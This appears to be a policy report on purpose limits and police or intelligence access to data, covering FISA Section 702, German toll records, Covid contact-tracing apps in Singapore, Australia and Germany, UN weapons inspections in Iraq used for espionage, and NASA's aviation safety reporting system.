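The surveillance court has repeatedly approved search rules that do not require a warrant, finding them consistent with the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. Some ordinary federal courts have been more sceptical. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a terrorism case, a federal appeals court in New York ruled in 2019 that searching stored Section 702 data for information about an American needs its own constitutional justification. The case went back to a district judge in Brooklyn, who held in a ruling published in January 2025 that the government should have obtained a warrant for its searches. The judge still allowed the evidence because officials had relied in good faith on the rules at the time.

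A district court's ruling does not bind other judges, and FBI staff still approve searches internally, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) confirms. A general warrant requirement would therefore probably have to come from Congress or a higher court.

The practical argument against requiring a warrant is strongest when the FBI is searching for information about victims. If foreign hackers are targeting a hospital, the FBI may want to find the relevant messages quickly, and it has no probable cause to suspect the hospital of anything. Congress could allow for this with an exception for emergencies or for people who consent to the search.

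Workload is a weaker objection to a warrant requirement than it was when the FBI ran millions of searches, but it still has some force. The surveillance court issued 278 individual orders in 2025. Even if several search terms often belong to one person, 7,413 terms could mean thousands of extra applications. Requiring a warrant only to read the results would mean fewer applications, because many searches find nothing.

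### How the sunset clause gives critics leverage

Supporters of Section 702 need votes from legislators who want changes to renew it. The renewal signed in 2018 required agencies to record every term used to search for information on Americans and to report how many ordinary criminal investigations the data had prompted. In 2024 House leaders shortened the extension from five years to two to win over critics, and an amendment requiring a warrant failed on a tied vote, 212 to 212.

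Renewals also encourage disclosure. ODNI began releasing the FBI's search counts with the 2021 figures, although the law did not require the FBI to publish them until 2024. ODNI published the opinion about the donors in May 2023, seven months before the law was due to expire, when officials had good reason to show that they had fixed the problem. But a separate law already required the release of significant court opinions, so the sunset clause was probably only part of the reason.

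It did not produce the March 2026 opinion. The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked the government to release it by 15 May, but the government refused. In a letter to colleagues on 3 June, Senator Ron Wyden (2026) said it described "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights and urged senators to read a classified summary before voting. The 2024 law set a 180-day deadline for reviewing such opinions for release, which passed on 13 September. In late October the opinion was still secret, according to Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*

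### The lapse in June 2026

The law was due to expire on 20 April 2026. House leaders lost votes on a five-year renewal and then on the 18-month renewal that President Trump wanted, New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported. Congress then extended the law to 30 April. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, with tougher criminal penalties and a new requirement for written FBI statements, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The next day Congress instead extended the law by another six weeks, and it lapsed on 12 June.

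The final dispute was partly about matters other than surveillance. CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026) reported that anger over Bill Pulte, named acting director of national intelligence, could cause the vote to fail. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt blamed Trump's attempt to tie renewal to a voting bill. A sunset clause gives leverage to anyone whose vote is needed, whether or not they care about surveillance. It can also end a useful protection, as when a law on sharing cyber threat information expired in 2025.

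The lapse changed little at first. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire, still subject to Section 702's rules and the court's oversight. The court had approved the programme in March, so by the Brennan Center's calculation, collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need an order for each target, which would be impractical for most of its 349,823 targets. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

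In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law. Supporters in both parties want to do so before the new Congress sits in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill, and expects the incoming Democratic majority to favour reform. More than 25 civil society groups oppose the plan and want a warrant requirement. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include Section 702 in the bill. If they do, members will be able to reject it only by voting against the whole defence bill, and the sunset clause will give critics much less leverage than it did in 2024.

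## Road tolls and contact tracing: records that police wanted

Police looking for a suspect or witness often want to know who was in a certain place at a certain time. Records from lorry tolls and Covid contact tracing can help with this. Governments said they would use these records only to charge tolls or control infection, but police in Germany, Singapore and Australia asked for them.

Six systems allow a rough comparison of limits on police access: Germany's lorry toll, Singapore's TraceTogether, Australia's COVIDSafe, Western Australia's SafeWA, and two German apps, Luca and the Corona-Warn-App. Some had a legal ban on police use from the start, and others got one only after police had asked for data. The Corona-Warn-App had no central record of contacts for police to request.

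### The German toll ban

Germany has charged lorries for using its motorways since 1 January 2005. A device in the lorry works out its position by satellite and sends the route to the operator, Toll Collect. The operator's records show the number plate, the route, and when and where the toll was due, which is enough to reconstruct a driver's movements.

The original toll act let officials use the data only to charge tolls and check payment. In August 2003, before the toll had begun, a local court in Gummersbach ordered the seizure of toll data despite this restriction. The case concerned a stolen container lorry that already carried Toll Collect's equipment. The court read the restriction narrowly, in light of the rules that let investigators obtain telephone records. According to Büllesbach's *Datenschutz bei Toll Collect* (2003), Toll Collect took the ruling to the federal freight office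 and the federal data protection commissioner.

The commissioner asked for a clarification, and in 2004 parliament added a sentence stating that "transmission, use or seizure of these data under other legal provisions is impermissible". The purpose clause had left the court to decide whether police could seize the records under a general power in another law, and the new sentence ruled that out. The same ban covers data from roadside checks, such as the driver's name and photographs of the lorry. The ban is now in the Bundesfernstraßenmautgesetz, the federal road toll act that replaced the original in 2011.

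Soon afterwards, the ban may have hindered a police investigation. On 17 November 2005, two lorries ran over and killed a car park attendant at a truck stop. Police suspected the drivers of two matching lorries with Dutch number plates, but had still not identified them eleven months later. Toll records might have shown which Dutch lorries had been on the motorway nearby.

In *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005), written that December, the Bundestag's research service concluded that parliament was entitled to rule out police use of toll data, and that the toll act overrode general police powers because it was more specific and more recent. The ban might be constitutionally doubtful if toll data were the only way to solve a capital crime, but the service saw too little evidence of that here. It still suggested that lawmakers consider bringing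 the toll act closer to general data protection law, which had an exception for prosecuting crimes.

In October 2006 the federal government went further, telling parliament in *Nutzung von LKW-Mautdaten für Fahndungszwecke* (2006) that it favoured opening the data to prosecutors, and possibly to police trying to prevent harm. It cited the attendant's death and the murder of an 18-year-old in Kassel, whose body police had found beside a motorway car park that July. The Kassel case was weaker support, because police had arrested a lorry driver within eight weeks after publishing a facial composite.

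The data protection authority of Schleswig-Holstein warned in 2005 that a first exception would start the limit's complete collapse. The civil liberties group Humanistische Union argued in *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer* that the Bundestag had agreed to the toll system only because of the strict ban.

The idea of opening German toll data to police came back in 2017, after Austrian toll data helped detectives identify a lorry driver whom a German court later convicted of murdering a jogger. The case is probably the best evidence that the German ban has a real drawback. Justice ministers discussed the idea, and *Mautdaten*, an article on a website of the liberal Free Democrats, called it unconstitutional and a breach of promise.

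The ban still appears to stand. A 2021 Bundestag bill dealt with using toll data as evidence in cases about unpaid tolls and as a source of statistics. The December 2025 amendment, published in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), changed rules on lorries' emission classes.

However, the ban covers only the toll system's own records. In November 2026 the Bundestag passed a law that requires hauliers, carmakers, repair shops and rental firms to give vehicle data to the domestic and foreign intelligence services on request. *Die Auto-Branche als verlängerter Arm der Geheimdienste* (Kurz, 2026) reports that the data include GPS positions, routes and parking places. An intelligence officer can now ask a haulier where a lorry went, without using the toll data.

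### Singapore's promise and the Criminal Procedure Code

Singapore's TraceTogether, available as a phone app or a small token, used Bluetooth to record which other devices had been nearby, but not their locations. The records stayed encrypted on the device for 25 days, and people who tested positive gave theirs to health officials, who used them to work out whom to contact.

From at least mid-2020, several ministers gave "blanket assurances" that the data would be used only for contact tracing, according to a parliamentary speech published by the opposition Workers' Party (2021). By January 2021, 78% of residents were taking part.

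On 4 January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether police would use TraceTogether data. Tan (2021) answered for the government, in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, that the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) let police obtain any data, including this data, for a criminal investigation. The next day Balakrishnan (2021), the minister in charge of the programme, said in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier." On 8 January, in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (Smart Nation and Digital Government Office, 2021), the government acknowledged its error and promised legislation.

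Singapore police had asked for TraceTogether data once, after a murder in May 2020. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) told parliament that they got nothing useful because the suspect's phone did not have the app. In the later *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*, the home affairs minister, Shanmugam, still reported only that one request.

The new law took effect on 1 March 2021. Under Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021), police could demand contact tracing data only for seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, killings, kidnapping, rape and drug crimes punishable by death. An official who used the data for anything else faced up to two years in prison or a fine of S$20,000, or both. Three other provisions made the limit harder to evade:

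- It applied despite any other written law, so police could no longer rely on the Criminal Procedure Code for lesser crimes.
- Anyone who received an unlawful demand for the data could refuse it.
- Ministers could not lengthen the list of offences by decree, so any addition needed a new act of parliament.

Within the police, an officer of at least inspector rank had to make the request and the Criminal Investigation Department had to approve it. Before the bill had even passed, several members of parliament pressed to widen access by adding molestation and offences against vulnerable people to the seven categories. The ministry agreed that the data would help solve such crimes, but refused because it considered them less serious than those already included.

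Singapore's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Bhatia (2021), defended the law as a limit on powers that police already had. It did limit their powers under the Criminal Procedure Code, but it still allowed access that ministers had told the public police would not have. The law is hard to call function creep in Koops's sense, because parliament debated the new use openly. The May 2020 request fits the definition better, because the public did not yet know that police could make such a request.

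The government shut TraceTogether down in January 2024. *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), says that by 1 February the government had deleted all the contact tracing data except the records from the murder case. The police request for those records produced nothing useful, but police will keep them indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence.

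### Two Australian apps, one with a law

Australia's federal government launched COVIDSafe, a Bluetooth app, in late April 2020. Its health minister had already issued a legal order restricting use of the data to contact tracing, with an exception for investigating breaches of the app's rules. The order overrode every other Australian law, including those giving police their powers. Parliament replaced the order with a statute within three weeks. Misuse of the data carried up to five years in prison, and the government had to delete the central records once the app was no longer needed.

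*When Trust Fails Purpose* (Morris and Bunn, 2023) contrasts this with SafeWA, which Western Australia launched that November. The state had already signed an agreement with the federal government on handling COVIDSafe data, so it knew of a model, but it passed no similar law for its own app.

SafeWA users scanned a code at the door of a café or shop, and the app recorded their name, phone number and email address with the place and time. The premier, Mark McGowan, promised on Facebook that only the health department's authorised contact tracers would be able to see the data. From 5 December 2020 people had to register when they entered certain venues, and those who refused could face up to 12 months in prison or a fine of up to A$50,000. By June 2021, 1.93 million people had signed up, in a state of about 2.67 million.

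Police wanted the data almost immediately. Nick Martin, a former motorcycle gang leader, was shot dead at a Perth racetrack on 12 December. Two days later police obtained an order for SafeWA records, and on 23 December they received data on 1,639 check-ins at the track, which they wanted mainly to find witnesses. By late May 2021 they had requested SafeWA data seven times, including for investigations into a stabbing, a possible breach of quarantine and an assault that left someone with a cut lip. Three of the requests succeeded, giving police data on more than 2,400 people.

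All of this was apparently lawful. Police used a general power to demand business records, and the health department would have committed an offence by refusing without a reasonable excuse. Morris and Bunn doubt that a check-in at a racetrack counts as one of the health department's business records, but the state's lawyers supported the police. The app's original privacy policy also allowed any disclosure that the law required, which contradicted the premier's promise.

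An existing rule barred prosecutors from using information that people gave under an emergency order as evidence against those people, except in a case about giving false information. The rule did not stop police from searching the data for witnesses or leads.

Christopher Dawson, Western Australia's police commissioner, was also the state's emergency coordinator and had signed the order that made check-in compulsory. He made no apologies for his officers' use of the check-in data, according to the Batemans Bay Post's *Top WA cop defends accessing tracing data*. Police also used data from the state's travel pass system, which they ran, in more than a dozen investigations.

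ZDNet's *Auditor finds WA Police accessed SafeWA data 3 times* reported that the health department disclosed the police requests in March 2021, when the state's auditor general was auditing the app and asked who had access to the data. That month, the head of the department warned the police commissioner that the access could damage public confidence. The government knew about the access by April, according to the Australian Privacy Foundation's *Police debacle leaves the McGowan government battling to rebuild public trust* (2021), but the public did not find out until June, when the government introduced a bill to stop it.

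The state parliament then passed a ban in two days. It covered all check-in data since 5 December 2020, stopped pending police requests and overrode conflicting laws on freedom of information and state records. Breaking the ban could lead to three years in prison. Parliament could presumably have passed the same short law in November, but by the time it acted in June, police already had the 2,400 people's data.

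### Luca and the Corona-Warn-App

Luca was a private check-in app that many German states bought for their health offices in 2021. Like SafeWA, it recorded who had visited a restaurant or bar and when. It stored the records centrally, encrypted so that the company could not read them. Both the venue and the local health office had to cooperate to decrypt them. Germany's infection protection law already allowed only health authorities to use such records, and only for contact tracing.

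Police in Mainz obtained Luca data despite the law and the encryption. In November 2021 a man suffered a fatal fall after leaving a restaurant. Police wanted to find witnesses, so they had the health office ask the restaurant to release its Luca data as if a guest had been infected. The restaurant did so, and police contacted 21 people who had been there. After journalists uncovered the case in January 2022, prosecutors admitted that they had no legal basis for using the data and apologised. Several states dropped Luca over the following months, though by then many health offices had also stopped tracing individual contacts.

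In the Corona-Warn-App, which the federal government launched in June 2020, phones instead exchanged random codes over Bluetooth and changed their own codes every few minutes. Someone who tested positive could choose to upload their codes. Every other phone then downloaded the list and compared it with the codes it had received, so no server held a record of who had met whom.

If the Mainz police had asked the operators for the names of everyone near the man that evening, the operators could not have supplied them, even under a court order. Seizing a phone would not have helped much either, because the codes it had received did not identify the people they came from. Germany passed no special law for the app, so the main barrier to police access was the app's design.

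Storing contact-tracing data on people's devices does not by itself keep it from police. TraceTogether stored its records on phones and tokens, but health officials had to be able to link the records to names so that they could call people. Any record that health officials could read was potentially useful to police, who had the power to demand the phone or token.

### Early laws and late ones

| System | When a law restricted police use | What police are known to have got |
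|---|---|---|
| German lorry toll | Purpose clause from the start; explicit ban on seizure in 2004, before the toll began | A court order for data in a 2003 theft case, before the explicit ban |
| COVIDSafe | At launch | Nothing |
| TraceTogether | About a year after launch, with seven exceptions | No useful data from one request |
| SafeWA | Seven months after launch | Data on more than 2,400 people |
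| Luca | Before the states adopted it | Contact details of 21 people, without a legal basis |
| Corona-Warn-App | No special law | Nothing; no central record of contacts existed |

The table suggests that early laws work better, but six systems are too few to prove it, and they also differed in other ways. SafeWA held names and places, so it was much more useful for finding witnesses than COVIDSafe, which recorded only who had been near whom. Police might have shown less interest in COVIDSafe even without a law.

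Passing a law early helps mainly because officials have to check the promise against existing police powers before anyone relies on it. Ministers in Singapore and Western Australia made promises that other laws contradicted. A lawyer drafting a ban at the outset would probably have noticed the conflict, because they would first have had to work out which powers the ban needed to override.

A law passed late can still be strict. Both governments were responding to a public outcry, but Western Australia's ban was stricter than Singapore's, apparently for political reasons. Singapore's ministers argued that police should have the data in serious cases, while Western Australia's government said it had always intended the data only for contact tracing.

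The wording of a purpose limit matters at least as much as its timing, because the limit does little if the police can still lawfully demand the data. Germany had a purpose clause for its toll data from the start, and the Gummersbach court still ordered a seizure. The later German wording, the COVIDSafe law and the eventual laws in Singapore and Western Australia all expressly override other laws.

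The Mainz case shows that even an early ban can fail if nobody refuses an unlawful request. The health office and the restaurant could each have stopped the disclosure, but neither did. A rule like Singapore's, which lets people ignore an unlawful demand, might have helped if the staff had known about it.

The public found out late wherever police had asked for app data. It learned of the police power from a parliamentary question in Singapore, from the government's move to ban the access in Western Australia, and from journalists in Germany. None of these systems routinely published the number of police requests, although eu-LISA does so for Eurodac. If Western Australia had published monthly counts, the first would probably have appeared in January 2021, five months before the government told the public.

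### What the limits cost

It is hard to measure how much restricting these records hinders the police. The only request for TraceTogether data produced nothing useful, and Martin's killer pleaded guilty, so no trial showed whether SafeWA data had helped to catch him. The German toll ban hinders police most clearly, because toll records can place a lorry near a crime when there are few other leads. The strongest argument for an exception like Singapore's is a case such as the attendant's death, where the crime is serious and the records might identify the driver.

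The argument for a complete ban is that people may stop cooperating if they expect police to see their data. The evidence for this is mixed. According to an ABC News report that Morris and Bunn cite, news of police access did not affect SafeWA check-ins. But check-in was compulsory, so people who objected could lawfully avoid it only by staying away from the venues. Police access is a greater risk to a voluntary scheme, because people can leave it.

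The Corona-Warn-App's design also had a drawback for public health. Officials could not see who had received a warning, phone them, check that they had isolated or map how an outbreak had spread. If 30 people caught Covid at a wedding, the app could warn guests whose phones had been close to an infected person's, but the health office could not learn from the app that the wedding was the source.

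Singapore considered Apple and Google's system for contact-tracing apps but dropped it in June 2020 as unsuited to local conditions, according to a Ministry of Foreign Affairs interview transcript, *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Skype Interview* (2020). With TraceTogether and other digital tools, Singapore cut the average time for contact tracing from four days to less than one and a half, OpenGov Asia reported. This shows why a health ministry might want named records, but not that the German design was slower, since a phone can warn its owner without waiting for an official to call. Once the ministry had named records, only the law kept them from the police.

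## UN weapons inspections in Iraq used for espionage

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for banned weapons from 1991 to 1998. Its inspectors had a legal right to enter any site in the country, and the United States used their access to gather intelligence on Iraq's armed forces and on the units guarding Saddam Hussein. Police who wanted toll or contact-tracing records were asking for information that a system already held, whereas American agencies used the inspections to collect additional information that the inspectors did not need and, in one operation, did not know about.

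### A commission that had to borrow

The UN Security Council created UNSCOM in April 1991 through Resolution 687, which set the terms of the Gulf War ceasefire. UNSCOM had to find Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, supervise their destruction, and then monitor Iraqi industry to keep the country from rebuilding them. The International Atomic Energy Agency did the same for nuclear weapons, with UNSCOM's help. Until Iraq disarmed, it could not freely export oil.

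In *Rolf Ekeus*, an oral history interview (Krasno, 1998), Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM until 1997, says he expected a technical job lasting about six months. The embargo was costing Iraq some $30 million a day, so he assumed Iraq would hand over its weapons quickly. Instead, Iraq hid them. In June 1991, guards kept inspectors out of a military base. The inspectors climbed a water tower and saw lorries leaving by the back gate. When they chased the lorries, which were carrying equipment for enriching uranium, Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads.

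Searching for hidden weapons required skills the UN did not have. It employed nobody who could interpret photographs from spy planes, for example, so UNSCOM recruited people who did this for governments, usually in intelligence services. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and paid them (United Nations, 2000). In *Shifting Priorities* (Scoblic and Rice, 2000), Ekéus said the Security Council had wanted to avoid creating a permanent bureaucracy.

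UNSCOM also borrowed equipment. In Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (2000), Ekéus describes a U-2 spy plane leased from the United States, with an American pilot formally under UNSCOM's command, and helicopters operated first by Germany and then by Chile.

All this help was lawful, because the Security Council had told governments in its resolutions to assist UNSCOM, including with information. About 40 did. David Kay, an American who led some of the early inspections, said in Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999) that he would probably have found nothing without satellite photographs and other intelligence. But he also called the arrangement "a bargain with the devil", because intelligence agencies would eventually use the access for their own work.

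### Help that also served the helpers

Some countries that helped the inspectors gained intelligence through ordinary cooperation. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who worked for UNSCOM, took U-2 photographs to Israel with Ekéus's permission. The Israelis could tell him who worked in a building or what cargo had gone in, and in return they saw American images of Iraq.

Eavesdropping made it harder to separate inspection from espionage, because the Iraqi units that hid the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein. An analyst listening to their radios for news of missile parts might also learn how they guarded Saddam.

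In 1996 and 1997, inspectors carried radio scanners around Iraq and recorded these units' coded messages. Lippman and Gellman (1999) report in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that UNSCOM then had the recordings delivered by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis. Time reported that Israel had supplied the scanners, and that by the end of 1997 UNSCOM's leaders feared for the inspectors' safety if the Iraqis searched them.

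UNSCOM knew about this operation and had asked for American help with it, but the United States gave UNSCOM's leaders only the material relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. American officials admitted in January 1999 that they had received intelligence this way. They called it a byproduct of the inspectors' mission, according to Lippman and Goshko's *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (1999), and denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam Hussein. They also blamed Iraq for giving the same units both jobs.

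That argument explains why the Americans collected the extra material, but not why they kept it. They could have destroyed whatever the inspectors did not need. Keeping it fits Koops's definition of function creep fairly well, since each recording looked like part of the agreed search while the collection as a whole also served a second purpose.

### Antennas in the camera relays

Another operation was closer to plain deception. UNSCOM staff had to drive out regularly to change the tapes and batteries in their cameras at Iraqi weapons sites. The United States offered to build a chain of radio relays that would send the pictures straight to UNSCOM's office in Baghdad. In March 1999, The Washington Post reported that the American technicians who installed the relays in 1996 had hidden antennas in them to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops.

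According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, this differed from the scanner operation in that UNSCOM did not know about it and it was designed to gather information unrelated to banned weapons. Ekéus, his successor Richard Butler and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all said they had not known about it.

The White House neither confirmed nor denied the story. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence and said everything it did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not say whether UNSCOM had been told. The Post relied on unnamed officials and documents. IPS, a news agency, later wrote that American officials had acknowledged planting listening devices in Iraq, though the officials may have meant the equipment UNSCOM had requested.

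### What the insiders said

Ritter, who resigned in August 1998, made the most serious accusations. According to *CIA Was With UN in Iraq for Years* (Shenon, 1999), he later wrote that the CIA had been placing staff, including paramilitary operatives, in inspection teams since 1992, and that an attempted coup in June 1996 coincided with an inspection. He also believed that the United States had used his team's findings to choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998. His evidence was that bombs had hit the sleeping quarters of Saddam Hussein's bodyguards at a barracks that only his team had visited.

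Butler doubted that information gained through UNSCOM had helped with the targeting, because the Pentagon had many other sources. He also told Scoblic (1999), in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, that Ritter had described meetings that never took place. Ritter was angry that officials had leaked news of an FBI investigation into his dealings with Israel. The Washington Post and The Boston Globe, citing sources in Annan's office, had also reported that the information helped with the targeting. The claim may be true, but neither Ritter's account nor the newspaper reports prove it.

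In January 1999 Butler denied that UNSCOM had helped anyone to spy. By July he was saying that some of his staff had passed information to their own governments, but he specified that he meant countries other than the United States. He also thought there was a credible argument that someone had added "an extra circuit" to equipment lent to UNSCOM, though he did not know if it was true.

Ekéus's account is probably the most credible, since he had spent years defending UNSCOM and had little to gain by discrediting it. In July 2002 he said on Swedish radio that the United States and other countries had manipulated the inspections for their own ends. According to BBC News, he said the Americans had sought information on how Iraq's security services were organised and on Saddam Hussein's whereabouts. Iraq's ambassador to the UN soon circulated the interview (Aldouri, 2002, *Ekeus accuses the United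 States of spying on Iraq*).

### How much the espionage cost

The inspections had stopped before the newspapers published their main stories on the espionage. Iraq banned searches for weapons on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October. The inspectors left on 16 December, just before four days of American and British air strikes, and the reports began on 6 January 1999.

Iraq's obstruction also began before the known espionage. Soldiers fired those warning shots in 1991, which was a year before the CIA joined the inspections, by Ritter's account, and five years before anyone installed the antennas. In *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, Amorim (1999) told the Security Council on behalf of a UN review panel that Iraq had also concealed the existence of its biological weapons programme until 1995.

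Espionage may still have made the obstruction worse. Iraq had been accusing inspectors of spying for years, and in 1997 it expelled the Americans among them. If Saddam Hussein believed inspectors were helping people who wanted to kill him, he had a reason to keep them out of his palaces whether or not the palaces held weapons. The inspectors could not easily tell that motive from an attempt to hide weapons.

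The clearest damage was to UNSCOM's chances of returning to Iraq. *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) describes diplomats' doubts that the inspection system would survive. Russia wanted to abolish UNSCOM, and the United States and Britain could hardly ask to restore the old arrangement. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

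Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC too, although the new body's rules addressed the complaints about spying. After the air strikes, Iraq had said it would discuss the return of inspectors only once the UN lifted its sanctions, but the resolution creating UNMOVIC offered only to suspend them. Inspectors did not return until November 2002, after nearly four years away, when the United States was threatening war. The search for an acceptable replacement explains at most the first year of that absence, and the dispute over sanctions probably explains most of the rest.

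The former officials gave other reasons for UNSCOM's failure. Ekéus said it failed only because the Security Council lost its unity. China, France and Russia had begun calling for looser sanctions within about a year of the war, and each had economic interests in Iraq. Kay blamed Iraq for undermining UNSCOM, but thought Ritter's disclosures had in effect ended it. That seems unfair to Ritter, because UNSCOM had already lost access to Iraq, and American intelligence ran the operation that did most to discredit UNSCOM.

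The gap in inspections damaged knowledge of Iraq's weapons. By April 2000, about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left. Butler said in July 1999 that he felt certain Iraq was making chemical and biological agents again, but he had no inspectors there to check. After the 2003 invasion, American-led search teams found no stockpiles of either.

### UNMOVIC's rules on staff and intelligence

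In March 1999, Amorim's panel proposed a purpose clause limiting the monitoring system to the tasks set by the Security Council. It also proposed having more inspectors on the UN's own payroll and a "one-way only" relationship with intelligence agencies, which could give information to the inspectors but receive none from them.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1284* (1999) made the staffing rule law by requiring UNMOVIC's inspectors to be international civil servants, whom the UN Charter forbids from taking instructions from any government. The rule on intelligence was in the organisational plan that the resolution required. Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's chairman, submitted the plan in April 2000, and the Council approved it a week later. Rice (2000), in *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan*, linked the intelligence rule directly to the allegations against UNSCOM.

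The plan turned these principles into working rules:

- The UN would pay the staff, and UNMOVIC could use experts paid by governments only in special circumstances, with the chairman's express approval.
- Intelligence could enter only through the chairman or a single office, whose head would assess it and pass sensitive material only to people chosen by the chairman.
- UNMOVIC's own technical division would install and maintain all its equipment.

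The equipment rule addressed the antennas most directly. A ban on passing information to governments would not have prevented their use for spying, because nobody at UNSCOM passed anything on. The technicians who installed the relays worked for the United States, and UNSCOM apparently did not find out what else the equipment could do.

Ekéus doubted that the new body was more of a UN organisation than UNSCOM. He said UNSCOM's borrowed staff had contracts with the same obligations as other UN field staff. If he was right, those obligations did not stop some of them from reporting to their own governments, so changing who employed the inspectors may have mattered more than changing the wording of their contracts. An inspector on loan from an army expects to return to it, and the army decides on his next promotion.

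The one-way rule would probably have prevented Ritter's exchange with Israel, which UNSCOM found useful. It also left a small gap, because UNMOVIC could still talk to intelligence agencies to clarify what they had sent and to say what it was interested in. If UNMOVIC asked about one warehouse, an agency could infer where the inspectors were looking.

UNMOVIC had little time to test any of this. Its inspectors worked in Iraq for less than four months before leaving ahead of the invasion in March 2003.

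### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, limits what inspectors can learn. It bans chemical weapons worldwide, and an organisation in The Hague inspects sites in member states, including ordinary chemical plants. The negotiators had to reassure companies and armed forces that inspections would not expose trade or military secrets. Ekéus chaired the negotiations in 1984 and 1987.

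The convention's confidentiality annex requires the inspectorate to request only the minimum information it needs. Staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. The head of the organisation can punish staff for a breach and, in serious cases, lift their immunity from prosecution.

The convention also provides for managed access, which lets the host country show inspectors what they need to see and shield the rest. It applies in particular to challenge inspections, which one member can demand if it suspects another of cheating. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has shielded is unrelated to the suspected violation.

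Suppose inspectors suspect that a drug factory is making nerve agent. The company can cover the controls that would reveal how it makes a new medicine, and let the inspectors take a sample from a pipe. The host may insist that they test the sample only for chemicals relevant to the convention. The inspectors then learn whether the pipe contains nerve agent, but not the recipe for the medicine.

Hosts can also check the inspectors' equipment on arrival and refuse anything that does not match its approved description. This check might have caught the antennas if the people doing it had known what to look for.

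Under managed access, a cover that protects a trade secret can also hide a weapon, so the Security Council gave UNSCOM, and later UNMOVIC, unrestricted access. Managed access suits a host that is mostly willing to prove its innocence, and it would have been a poor fit for Iraq in 1991. It is also untested in challenge inspections, its hardest use, because no member demanded one in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years.

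### Access without a stored record

The antennas would still have picked up the same military messages if UNSCOM had put strict limits on its stored data, such as encrypting its files, logging every search and deleting everything each month. The Americans needed only a reason to put equipment in Iraq, which the inspections gave them.

The same problem can arise when government agencies get access to AI models before release. If a tester also used the model to plan a break-in, the agency could still send the developer an accurate report and delete all the test data on time. An auditor who checked only the report and the stored results would find nothing wrong, because the misuse happened while the tester had access to the model.

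## Aviation safety reports and cyber threat data: limits on use against the reporter

American pilots and other aviation workers send the government roughly 100,000 reports a year about things that went wrong, including their own mistakes. Companies also send the government technical details of attacks on computer networks. Both kinds of reporting are voluntary, and the law limits how officials can use the information against whoever supplied it.

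The aviation and cyber schemes are fairly close to AI evaluation because participants who distrust them can withhold information. A pilot can decide not to file a report, and AI developers often choose how much access to give testers. Iraq, by contrast, had to admit UN inspectors whether or not it trusted them.

### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could fly at that point in the approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

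The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975 and promised some immunity to those who used it. Pilots distrusted the scheme because the FAA can also suspend or revoke their licences. A pilot who reported flying 500 feet below the assigned altitude would be admitting this to the agency that could punish it.

The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research and has no power over licences, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 with FAA funding, and has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

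The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip of the form. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date, mail it back to the reporter and keep no copy. They also remove details that could identify the flight, so the public database gives the month instead of the day and leaves out the airline's name.

Once NASA has returned the identification strip to the reporter, it cannot tell the FAA who wrote the report, even if it wants to. This is a technical limit like the one in Germany's Corona-Warn-App, except that it takes effect only after a few days. Until then, the reporter depends on NASA keeping its promise.

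### What the FAA may still punish

Section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations bars the FAA from using ASRS reports, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action, except for information about accidents and crimes. NASA passes accident reports to the FAA and the accident investigators with the reporter's name still on them. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA.

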